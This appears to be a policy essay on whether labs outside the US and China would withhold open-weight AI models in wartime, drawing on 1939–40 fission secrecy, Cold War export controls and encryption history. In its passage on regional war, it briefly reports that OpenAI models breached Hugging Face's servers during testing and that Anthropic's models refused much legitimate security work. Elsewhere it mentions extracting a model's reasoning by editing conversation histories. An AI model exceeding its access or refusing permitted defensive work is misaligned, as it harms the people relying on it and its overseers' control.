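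Defence contracts also favour secrecy. Mistral already supplies the French military, and Mensch told French lawmakers in May 2026 that letting foreign AI become deeply embedded in the armed forces would create an "irreparable" dependency. An army gains little from publication of the model it uses. An enemy with the same weights could privately test millions of inputs until it found some that made the model fail, then use them in the field. Even if the army used a specially trained version, some of those attacks might still work because the two models would be similar.

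### The reasons in three kinds of war

The table gives a judgement of how each reason to publish would change for a lab in a third country. The entries for a general war apply to a lab whose government is fighting on the American side.

| Reason | Crisis | Regional war | General war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who fear a cutoff | Slightly stronger | Much stronger | Strong, but private copies would often do |
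| Developers | No real change | Stronger if Chinese releases stop | Weaker |
| Recruitment | No real change | Probably stronger | Weaker as staff move to defence work |
| National prestige | No real change | Stronger | Weaker, perhaps reversed |
| Academic careers | No real change | No real change | Weaker for military subjects |
| Open-access rules | No real change | No real change | Weak if funders allow exceptions |

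A crisis would probably end before many customers changed suppliers, since a large bank can take months to approve a new AI system. Customers would worry more, but a lab could hold a release for a month and lose almost no business. A doctoral student can also wait a few weeks to post a paper.

Demand for open models would rise most in a regional war. European companies would be at peace and still operating, but the American government would have strong reasons to control who used the best American models. Cyberattacks would probably increase too, and closed models sometimes refuse to help with legitimate defence. In July 2026, after OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, Hugging Face's security team turned to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

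China supplies most of the strongest alternatives to Mistral's models and might withdraw them. In 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* also describes a Chinese expert panel's proposal to keep the most sensitive models for domestic use or not release them publicly. If Beijing restricted access during a war, demand for Mistral's models would probably grow over several months as the Chinese models already in circulation became outdated. Mistral would also lose the chance to host future Chinese models.

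In a general war, allied governments and their suppliers would still want AI that nobody could switch off, but they could get private copies instead of relying on published models. Prestige might become a reason not to publish, because a minister who had praised a national model would be embarrassed if the enemy used it. Some researchers would move to defence work, while others would refuse it and perhaps leave for a neutral country. Academics in fields unrelated to defence would still need to publish papers. Most of a university's AI research would have little obvious military use, so stopping all of it would be hard to justify.

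### When publishing is worth the risk

A simple rule helps show how these pressures combine. Let *V* be what a lab gains from publishing a model rather than keeping the weights private, *p* the probability that someone punishes it for publishing, and *L* the loss if that happens. The lab should publish if:

*V* > *p* × *L*

The break-even probability is *V* divided by *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that publication is worth €200 million to a company in new customers and services, and punishment would cost it €2 billion in delayed chips and lost American business. The break-even probability is 10 percent. The company should publish if it thinks the risk is 5 percent, which makes its expected loss €100 million, but not if it thinks the risk is 20 percent, which makes the expected loss €400 million.

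A university has less to gain from a release than a company does, but the US government can also do less to hurt it. Suppose the release is worth €5 million to the university in grants, reputation and recruitment, and American retaliation would cost it €10 million in cloud services and joint projects. The table compares the university with two companies, using invented figures for all three and a 20 percent chance of punishment for each.

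| Lab | Value of publishing | Loss if punished | Break-even probability | Choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that needs many new chips | €200 million | €2 billion | 10% | Withhold |
| Company with enough chips for years | €200 million | €500 million | 40% | Publish |
| University | €5 million | €10 million | 50% | Publish |

The university publishes even though it gains only a fortieth as much as the companies, because the decision depends on the gain relative to the possible loss. The two companies would earn the same from the release and differ only in how badly the US government could hurt them.

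War would change both the value of publishing and the possible loss. If Chinese releases stopped and the value of publishing doubled to €400 million, the first company's break-even probability would rise to 20 percent. If its possible loss also doubled, the probability would return to 10 percent. An allied government could also reward companies for keeping their models private. If a €100 million defence contract depended on it, the net gain from publishing would fall from €200 million to €100 million, and the break-even probability would fall to 5 percent.

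A delay can be better than either immediate publication or permanent secrecy. Suppose the first company faces a 15 percent chance of punishment if it publishes now. Its expected result is €200 million minus €300 million, a loss of €100 million. If waiting six months halved the value of the release but cut the risk to 2 percent, the expected result would be €100 million minus €40 million, a gain of €60 million. Many companies would probably see their choice this way in a regional war, so longer staged releases are more likely than a complete stop.

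The rule treats a lab as indifferent to risk, but a company that could go bankrupt would want a margin of safety and might withhold at a much lower probability. The rule also works badly for criminal penalties. A researcher whose own government threatened prison, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier, would probably not weigh that against €5 million in benefits to the university. Universities are harder for Washington to punish than chip-dependent companies are, but national law applies just as much to their staff.

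### Whether companies will close their best models anyway

A sceptic could say that war would make little difference because commercial labs will stop publishing their best models anyway. Training costs keep rising, and a company with a leading product has good reason to charge for access. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but has since kept its most advanced models private. Alibaba published many of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but not the largest, Qwen3-Max.

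Mistral moved in the opposite direction, from withholding its strongest new models in mid-2025 to publishing Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records, however, that Mistral disclosed nothing about the training data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the same licence for Mistral Small 4. AI Productivity's *Mistral Releases 128-Billion Parameter Open-Weight Model on Hugging Face* describes the subsequent release of Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters.

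| Mistral model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Private |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Private |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Public |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Public, custom licence |

Mistral's position in the market probably explains much of this. Large 4 scored 26 at its release on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The Chinese open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32, and Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. A company that far behind can't easily sell access to its model on quality alone, so control and continuity are a large part of what it offers. Mistral also gives away less by publishing than Google would.

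The sceptic could therefore still be right about a future Mistral. If the company caught up with the American labs, it would have more to gain from keeping its weights private, and the tighter licence on Large 4 may be an early sign of that. But if Mistral withheld its next flagship during a war, its record up to late 2026 suggests that the war would be a more likely reason than an existing commercial trend.

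## Whether shared secrecy works if one country keeps publishing

War might persuade Mistral to hold back its best model, but a lab in Switzerland or Abu Dhabi could still publish an equally good one. The labs that had withheld their models would then have given up customers and prestige without keeping much from China. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when a small group in New York tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of print and a laboratory in Paris refused to join them.

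### Szilard's letter to Joliot

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no university post, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. He wanted to keep any such finding from Germany.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a nuclear laboratory at the Collège de France in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep the subject out of journals and might ask colleagues in Britain and France to do the same. He made no definite request, but promised to cable if the Americans reached a decision.

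No cable came for two months. Meanwhile Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, thinks this gave the French every reason to expect that Fermi would publish first if they waited. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski found that fission does release neutrons, and *Nature* printed their note in March.

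Two groups at Columbia had made the same discovery. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view, and the journal agreed to wait. When Fermi heard about the French note, he wanted to publish everything.

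Szilard still wanted to keep silent. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he argued that the Americans could read the French results while the French saw none of theirs, so Joliot "would have to come around". His argument is reasonable when the silent side has results the publisher badly wants. It would be weaker for AI, because leading American labs already keep most of their best methods private, so a French lab that kept publishing would lose little that it now receives.

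On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the group's first proper offer to Halban in Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, as did a rival American group in Washington. The editor of the *Physical Review* was also helping. The plan mainly lacked French agreement.

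### Why Joliot refused

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's neutron research. Szilard answered that this research concerned a harmless side effect and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing at once. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, which would also have made a chain reaction look possible.

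Joliot explained himself in a letter on 19 April. He agreed with the principle of a pact, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He also noted that journals and newspapers were already explaining how much energy fission might release. He told Szilard these were his only reasons.

Joliot's colleagues later remembered several more reasons, according to Weart. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they wanted funding for industrial nuclear power, which would be harder to get if a rival published first. They doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected private copies to leak. These recollections date from long after the events, but they are quite believable, since Joliot had little reason to discuss money and rivalry in a letter to a competitor.

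The American side then gave way too. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the results and sworn him to secrecy. When George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, heard that this physicist knew the results, he assumed the pact had failed and decided to publish. AI labs could easily make the same mistake, since a lab that is privately withholding a model looks much like one that is late. Rumours of a coming release might be enough to make others publish first.

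The April paper led the physicist George Thomson, in Britain, to decide to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. It also led scientists in Germany to write separately to the education ministry and the War Office. In his draft notes, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard wrote that the attempt at secrecy collapsed when Joliot published and declined to cooperate. But in July 1939 he was more hopeful, and told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and that physicists might still manage "a sort of second line of defense".

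### The neptunium paper and the journal committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists published almost as freely as before. Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates might be in roughly the same position in a US–China war.

The American government left secrecy to the physicists. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how a nuclear reactor could work and asked the journal not to print it yet. According to his draft notes, he also used the paper to press the government for money, even though he was the strongest advocate of secrecy. A federal committee had promised $6,000 for uranium research the previous October and then gone quiet. Albert Einstein wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government was not interested, and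 the committee met again and asked Szilard to hold it back. A modern lab with a powerful model could also threaten to publish to get money.

That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but he withheld it when Pegram asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and abandoned it for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

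On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a new element, neptunium, which was the first step towards making plutonium, the material in the Nagasaki bomb. A few weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper describing this route to plutonium. McMillan and Abelson published because they hadn't seen that their work on new elements was relevant to fission, not because they had refused to cooperate.

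Scientists protested from as far away as Britain, which was at war and had stopped publishing such work. Their complaint helped settle the argument in America. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently taken charge of a subcommittee on uranium publications at the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The subcommittee released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, and about a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the subcommittee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission.

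### What made secrecy possible in 1940

By June 1940 the war had changed scientists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was essentially on a war footing. A US–China war could change minds in Paris or Toronto just as quickly, especially if French or Canadian forces were fighting. People in a country that stayed out might take much longer to accept secrecy, although American scientists accepted it in 1940 while their country was still neutral.

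Breit also had fewer people to persuade. British, French and German scientists had already stopped publishing, and German troops were overrunning France, so he mostly needed other Americans to agree. A pact covering the largest open models might need only a handful of labs outside the United States and China, but one covering training methods would need far more, because a small university group can discover a useful method even if it can't train a large model.

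The physicists' greatest advantage in keeping research secret was that they needed journals to publish it. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office at the *Physical Review*, so a few letters to editors could reach most of the people who mattered. An AI lab can post its own weights and papers, and no hosting site has a monopoly. AI would have a similar checkpoint only if the law required labs to show a model to someone before release.

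Breit's promise of delayed credit would be easier to copy. A researcher could post a cryptographic hash of a paper, a short code calculated from the text, and later use it to prove that the paper existed when they posted the hash. This might satisfy a university hiring committee, but it wouldn't help a bank that wanted a model it could run itself.

The neptunium paper shows that goodwill would not be enough either. Researchers at a neutral university might publish a cheaper way to train medical models without knowing that it also solved a problem in a secret military project. Someone who knew the secret would have to read the paper before publication to catch it, and asking the researchers to withhold it would hint at why it mattered. Szilard took that risk with Turner, a colleague at an American university, but an American official might be less willing to take it with strangers in Zurich.

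### How quickly the odds fall

Suppose *n* labs could each release something important, and each independently stays silent with probability *q*. Secrecy holds only if all of them stay silent, which has a probability of:

*q*ⁿ

If six labs each have a 0.9 probability of keeping their work secret, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. For that probability to reach 0.9, each lab's would have to be about 0.983.

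| Number of labs | Chance all stay silent if each has a 0.9 chance | Chance each lab needs for an overall chance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.983 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.995 |

Secrecy is less likely to hold in a long war. If six labs each had a new model every six months and decided independently each time whether to publish, the chance that none of them would publish over two years would be 0.53⁴, or about 8 percent.

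But the labs' decisions would not be independent. One American threat to chip supplies, or one Chinese attack on allied territory, could push several labs towards silence at once. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of strong common pressure, under which each lab stays silent with probability 0.99, and a 20 percent chance of weak pressure, under which the probability is only 0.54. Each lab's average is still 0.9. The chance that all six stay silent is now:

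0.8 × 0.99⁶ + 0.2 × 0.54⁶ ≈ 0.76

Common pressure raises the probability from 0.53 to 0.76, even though the average lab is no more cooperative. The simple formula is therefore probably too pessimistic for labs in allied countries, which would face many of the same pressures.

The estimate of 0.76 that all six labs would stop publishing may be too optimistic about labs elsewhere. If a seventh lab in a neutral country felt none of the pressure on the other six and had an even chance of publishing, the probability that all seven would stop would be 0.38. Silencing the six could also persuade the seventh to publish, because every customer who wanted open weights would have to come to it.

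The calculation also counts any release as a complete failure, though a release that comes late or gives China nothing new may do the pact little harm.

### How long withholding would delay China

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups take to find a substitute for an AI model that a lab withholds. A substitute could come from theft, distillation, another country's release, or a group's own research. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of having found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

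Commey assumes, for illustration, that a sophisticated adversary such as a state finds substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. The adversary then has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, so publishing the model today adds 39 percentage points to its chance of having the capability by then. Commey assumes a slower rate of 0.70 for defenders, such as companies protecting their networks, so publication adds 50 points to their chance. If the model is equally useful to both groups, withholding it for a year hurts the defenders more than the adversary.

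The result depends on which group is faster. In another of Commey's examples, the adversary's rate is 0.2, the defenders' is 1.5, and publication adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected capability as to the defenders'. Commey chose all these rates to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The model adds the rates for independent routes, so it can be used to estimate how much a single holdout matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's other routes to a general-purpose model have a combined rate of 2.5 a year and that third-country releases add 0.5. Stopping those releases would lengthen China's average wait from 4 months to 4.8. If the item were instead an unusual training method, and China's other routes had a combined rate of only 0.2, stopping the releases would lengthen the wait from 17 months to five years. A pact to stop them would therefore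 be very valuable for the training method but nearly worthless for the general-purpose model.

Commey's model also covers staged release. Defenders with early access gain a head start only if they put protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which they do so and τ is the length of the early-access period in years, the probability of a head start is:

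μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a three-week period like the one before Mistral released Large 4 gives a 13 percent chance, and six months gives 60 percent. A government that wanted early access for defense would therefore have good reason to ask for much more than three weeks.

The model's most important limitation here is that it assumes there are no common shocks, and a war would be an enormous one. The United States could cut off chips and hosted models on the same day that allied labs stopped publishing. China would then lose several routes at once, and any lab still publishing would matter more to it than peacetime rates would lead one to expect.

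### European and Chinese open models compared

In late 2026, the best open model from a third country was weaker than the best Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis ranked a preview of Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

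The preview of Mistral Large 4 trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by one point, 38 to 39, on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use in early October, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). On 27 October the firm switched to a new version, in which 60 percent of the tests use private questions or secret answers. Large 4's score fell to 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. The finished model trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by six points on the new version.

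Scores from the two versions are not comparable, but the newer version is probably the better guide because developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have never seen. *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a review by Maier (2026), also ranked Large 4 in the middle.

Hacking is a possible exception. Mistral claims, according to Nolan, that Large 4 is the best open model for cyber defence, but it and China's GLM-5.3-Flash both scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's cyber index in the October tests. Chinese models are also cheap to use for hacking. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A Chinese military unit would gain little from downloading Large 4 unless the model found flaws that the Chinese models missed.

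China's lead over Europe might shrink in a war. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher measures, so it had reason to stress this. But if it is even partly right, Chinese labs depend on access that Washington and American companies can restrict.

The US government and American AI companies had already begun to restrict China's access to American AI. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, a technique that had helped people extract its models' reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the government and the companies. If the United States cut off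 that access completely, a European release in the second year of a war could be worth much more to China than Large 4 was in 2026. A release in the first few months would probably make little difference, because China would still have its existing models.

New methods are a stronger reason for secrecy, especially if Chinese labs were short of chips. Fermi's carbon measurement shows how small a valuable result can be. The Germans already knew the general idea of a reactor but lacked one number that would have told them which material to use. A similarly small result in an AI paper, such as evidence that a promising training method stops working in very large models, could save a rival months of failed experiments.

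American and Chinese labs could both read a published paper, so publication would not necessarily shift the balance towards China. Both sides would gain if the method was new to American labs, but almost all the benefit would go to China if American labs were already using it in secret. A European lab usually couldn't tell which was true, and the US government might not want to say.

### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

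The main argument in 2026 was about peacetime restrictions, and it began with Chinese models. In July, speculation grew that the Trump administration might restrict open models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Technology companies opposed such limits in a letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Mistral was among the first 25 signatories, so a French company was lobbying Washington with an argument about American leadership. OpenAI signed later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

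The signatories accepted that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but opposed a ban. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models, and that more people examining a model will find more of its faults. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

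Anthropic replied in a statement that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Its greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build models stronger than America's. The most dangerous might be a secret model made only for the Chinese military and security services, which no publication rule would affect. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

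The two sides agreed on more than the public argument suggested, but they disagreed about whether openness favours defenders. Anthropic thought it was at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Anthropic's argument is stronger here, because the letter generalises from software, where a defender can often fix a flaw within days. Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models.

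*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, proposes an intermediate approach. Release conditions would tighten as models become more capable, and some models would get only a restricted release. The paper also calls for better safeguards inside models and stronger defences in areas such as power grids and DNA synthesis. It acknowledges that current safeguards are weak and that thousands of versions of open models with their protections removed are already available.

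The tiered proposal suits wartime better than a general ban would, because it would restrict only the few models that might give China something new. But it depends on other countries' cooperation. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it in 2025, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that no single jurisdiction can contain open models, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards unmonitored channels.

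Compulsory testing could give governments something like the control that journal editors had in 1940, because officials would see each capable model before the public did. Anthropic says such testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they endanger it too. China would be very unlikely to cooperate on anything broader during a war. An allied testing system could still delay the release of a French or Canadian model with unusual hacking or biological abilities, but it would miss a training method described in a paper unless governments also asked to read research before publication.

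## How allies and neutrals behaved under earlier technology embargoes

Since 1949 the United States has repeatedly asked other countries to keep technology from a rival. Allies and neutrals usually agreed when the technology was a machine or a raw material, though they often took months to agree and kept some of the trade going. They were much less willing to restrict published knowledge.

### CoCom and the countries outside it

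The United States imposed strict controls on trade with communist countries in 1948. At meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, the country and its European NATO allies, except Iceland, set up a secret group to coordinate their export bans. The group became known as CoCom, after its Coordinating Committee. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use items, made decisions by informal consensus and lasted until 1994.

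Sweden and Switzerland refused to join. Both had stayed out of the Second World War and could make many of the goods that CoCom members no longer sold to the Soviet bloc. European members didn't want to ban exports that a neutral competitor would then supply, so Washington needed the neutrals' help to keep its own allies in line. It got that help by exploiting their need for American technology and raw materials, according to Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *No room for neutrality?*

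In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted limits on Swedish-made goods too, so they restricted and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 the Swedish government unofficially promised to avoid selling such goods to communist countries where possible.

Sweden kept the arrangement quiet. The government told companies to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials if it blocked an order. An AI lab today could similarly claim that a model needed more safety testing.

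Staying outside CoCom did not give Sweden more freedom. Denmark, a member, could join other small countries in resisting American proposals, while Sweden negotiated alone and had to keep proving that it could be trusted. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries. A Swiss lab might face more American suspicion than a French one and have fewer allies to help it resist American demands.

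Austria had less control over its own trade because Soviet and Western troops occupied it until 1955. American and Austrian officials set up a joint system in 1948 to stop strategic sales to the East, and an American committee in Vienna monitored shipments. But when Austria liberalised its trade in December 1955, it could no longer monitor imports and exports closely. Finland, which bordered the more powerful Soviet Union, also stopped re-exports of Western goods but refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper.

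The neutrals complied in 1951 because they were under American pressure and depended on the United States, but also because they sympathised with it. A British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and many Finnish industrialists were strongly anti-communist. In a war over Taiwan, third countries would still depend on American chips, but polls from 2026 suggest that Europeans would have less sympathy for the United States.

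### The Hotz–Linder agreement

Switzerland had promised to hold its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level. The British and French thought that was enough, but the Americans didn't. In spring 1951 the United States stopped licensing most goods on its strictest control lists for export to Switzerland until the Swiss answered its demands, according to the US State Department's *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*. Only about 6 percent of Swiss trade was with the Soviet bloc, so it had far more to lose in the West.

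Dodis' index of cabinet minutes, *1951, Protokolle zur 1.-94. Sitzung*, records that Swiss ministers discussed monitoring exports on 11 June with possible American demands in mind. In early July an American delegation led by Harold Linder came to Bern. The Swiss argued that neutrality required "normal trade" with both sides and that an embargo was impossible. Linder replied that their proposal would double the 1949–50 level of exports, and that he could not recommend licensing Swiss purchases from the United States. Patterson (1951), the American minister in Bern, reported that Linder's firmness had shaken the Swiss.

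On 23 July the two sides reached an oral agreement, named after Linder and the Swiss trade official Jean Hotz. Switzerland agreed to cut exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level, a limit somewhat looser than CoCom's rules. The historian Sacha Zala says in Swissinfo's *Five events that shaped contemporary Swiss-American relations* that Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper.

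The deal left Swiss companies free to sell some of their own advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. By 1987 the annual limit was 55–60 million Swiss francs, or about $37–40 million, according to the CIA's *Switzerland* (1987). Because the limit was on value, a cheap but militarily important instrument used up very little of it. Swiss officials also refused to discuss sensitive sales with the Americans in advance, because they thought doing so would amount to joining CoCom.

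Swiss companies could export Western components inside their own products if the components were hard to remove and made up no more than 10 to 15 percent of the product's value. By that reasoning, a model trained in Zurich on American chips would count as Swiss, because it contains no part of the chips.

Accounts differ on how long the agreement lasted. Jensen-Eriksen writes that the Swiss government ended it in September 1954 but went on restricting trade, while the CIA treated it as the basis of Swiss policy more than three decades later. Either way, the restrictions lasted longer than the crisis that led to them. A neutral that agreed to withhold AI models during a war might also find it hard to stop when the war ended.

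The Swiss and Swedish arrangements covered trade in goods and the private know-how that went with them. Universities in both countries continued to publish in open journals. A government could therefore comply with most of what Washington wanted without asking scientists to keep anything secret.

### Cryptography and the Israeli patent

Encryption is a closer comparison, because a published method can be as useful to an army as a machine is. For most of the Cold War the United States treated encryption products as munitions. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, warned that presenting the new RSA encryption method at a conference might break export law. The agency said he had acted on his own.

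Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes how the NSA then tried to get researchers to cooperate voluntarily. In 1981 an academic panel proposed that researchers send papers before publication to the agency, which could suggest changes or ask them not to publish. The arrangement resembled the American fission committee of 1940, but it gave the NSA no influence over researchers in other countries.

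Washington gained this kind of power over three Israeli researchers only because they sought an American patent. Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute, had designed a way for a smart card to prove its identity without revealing its secret numbers. A card reader sends random challenges, and the card gives answers that only someone with the secrets could reliably produce.

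The researchers applied for the patent on 9 July 1986. The application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. The office imposed a secrecy order on 6 January 1987 at the US Army's request. The researchers had to warn every American who had seen the work that disclosing it could bring two years in prison or a $10,000 fine. They also had to tell the office which foreigners had seen it.

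By then the work had been public for months. The researchers had presented it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a large mathematics congress in Berkeley. Posting from Toronto, Outerbridge (1987) shared a news report about the order in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* and encouraged other internet users to request the paper while they could.

Shamir still took the order seriously enough to tell the organisers of a New York conference that they had to destroy their copies of the paper, and he asked for their advice. Colleagues contacted officials and a *New York Times* reporter, and the NSA apparently intervened on the researchers' side. The government withdrew the order, officially because the inventors were not Americans, and the team presented the paper that May. The patent appeared in May 1988, according to *The Patents That Built The Security of The Internet*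 (2020).

The Israeli case shows that a threat can affect foreign researchers even when the threat makes little practical sense. But a lab that posts model weights doesn't need an American patent, so the US government would have to threaten it another way.

Research abroad also continued. *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, by Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio in Montreal, publicly analysed weaknesses in the Israeli scheme. Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau worked on related methods in Montreal, in Amsterdam and at MIT, and described them in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (1987). An American rule would have directly covered only the work at MIT.

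### How the controls on published encryption ended

In the 1990s, American companies had to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. Programmers outside the United States gave away strong encryption and wrote much of the encryption software that the internet came to use. Tatu Ylönen released SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers securely, in Finland in 1995. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a library that became the basis of OpenSSL, which many websites still use.

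The allies' rules were mostly looser than America's. In 1991 CoCom exempted software in the public domain, including encryption, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, kept the exemption. Some countries, including Australia, France and New Zealand, did not apply it to encryption. But Australia's law then covered only physical exports, so Young and Hudson could post their code online. In 1998 American diplomats persuaded the Wassenaar members to limit exports of strong commercial encryption software, but published software stayed exempt.

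American programmers found ways around the rules too. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the government did not treat as a controlled export. European volunteers later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and put the program online from Norway.

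American courts also began to protect source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that requiring a license to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government allowed people to post encryption source code after notifying officials. inno3 credits *Bernstein* and *Junger v. Daley* with forcing the change, but an appeals court did not decide *Junger* until April. Industry lobbying and foreign competition probably mattered at least as much as the courts.

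In October 2000 the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as its new encryption standard, benefiting from open foreign research that its own controls could not stop. A few skilled people with ordinary computers can design a cipher, but training a strong AI model takes thousands of chips. If a foreign AI group stopped publishing, far fewer others could replace it.

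### Dutch restrictions on ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the export of one to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, too little for American law to control the sale, so US officials had to persuade the Dutch to block it.

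American officials lobbied the Dutch government for more than a year to stop ASML from selling a chipmaking machine to China. ASML's export licence expired on 30 June 2019, and in July American officials gave the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on the risks of selling China the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine.

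In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. The Dutch announced new controls in March, published them in June and put them into effect on 1 September. The controls covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are an older type but can still make fairly advanced chips. It took about 11 months from the US request for the Dutch controls to take effect, even though the Dutch government dealt with only one main company.

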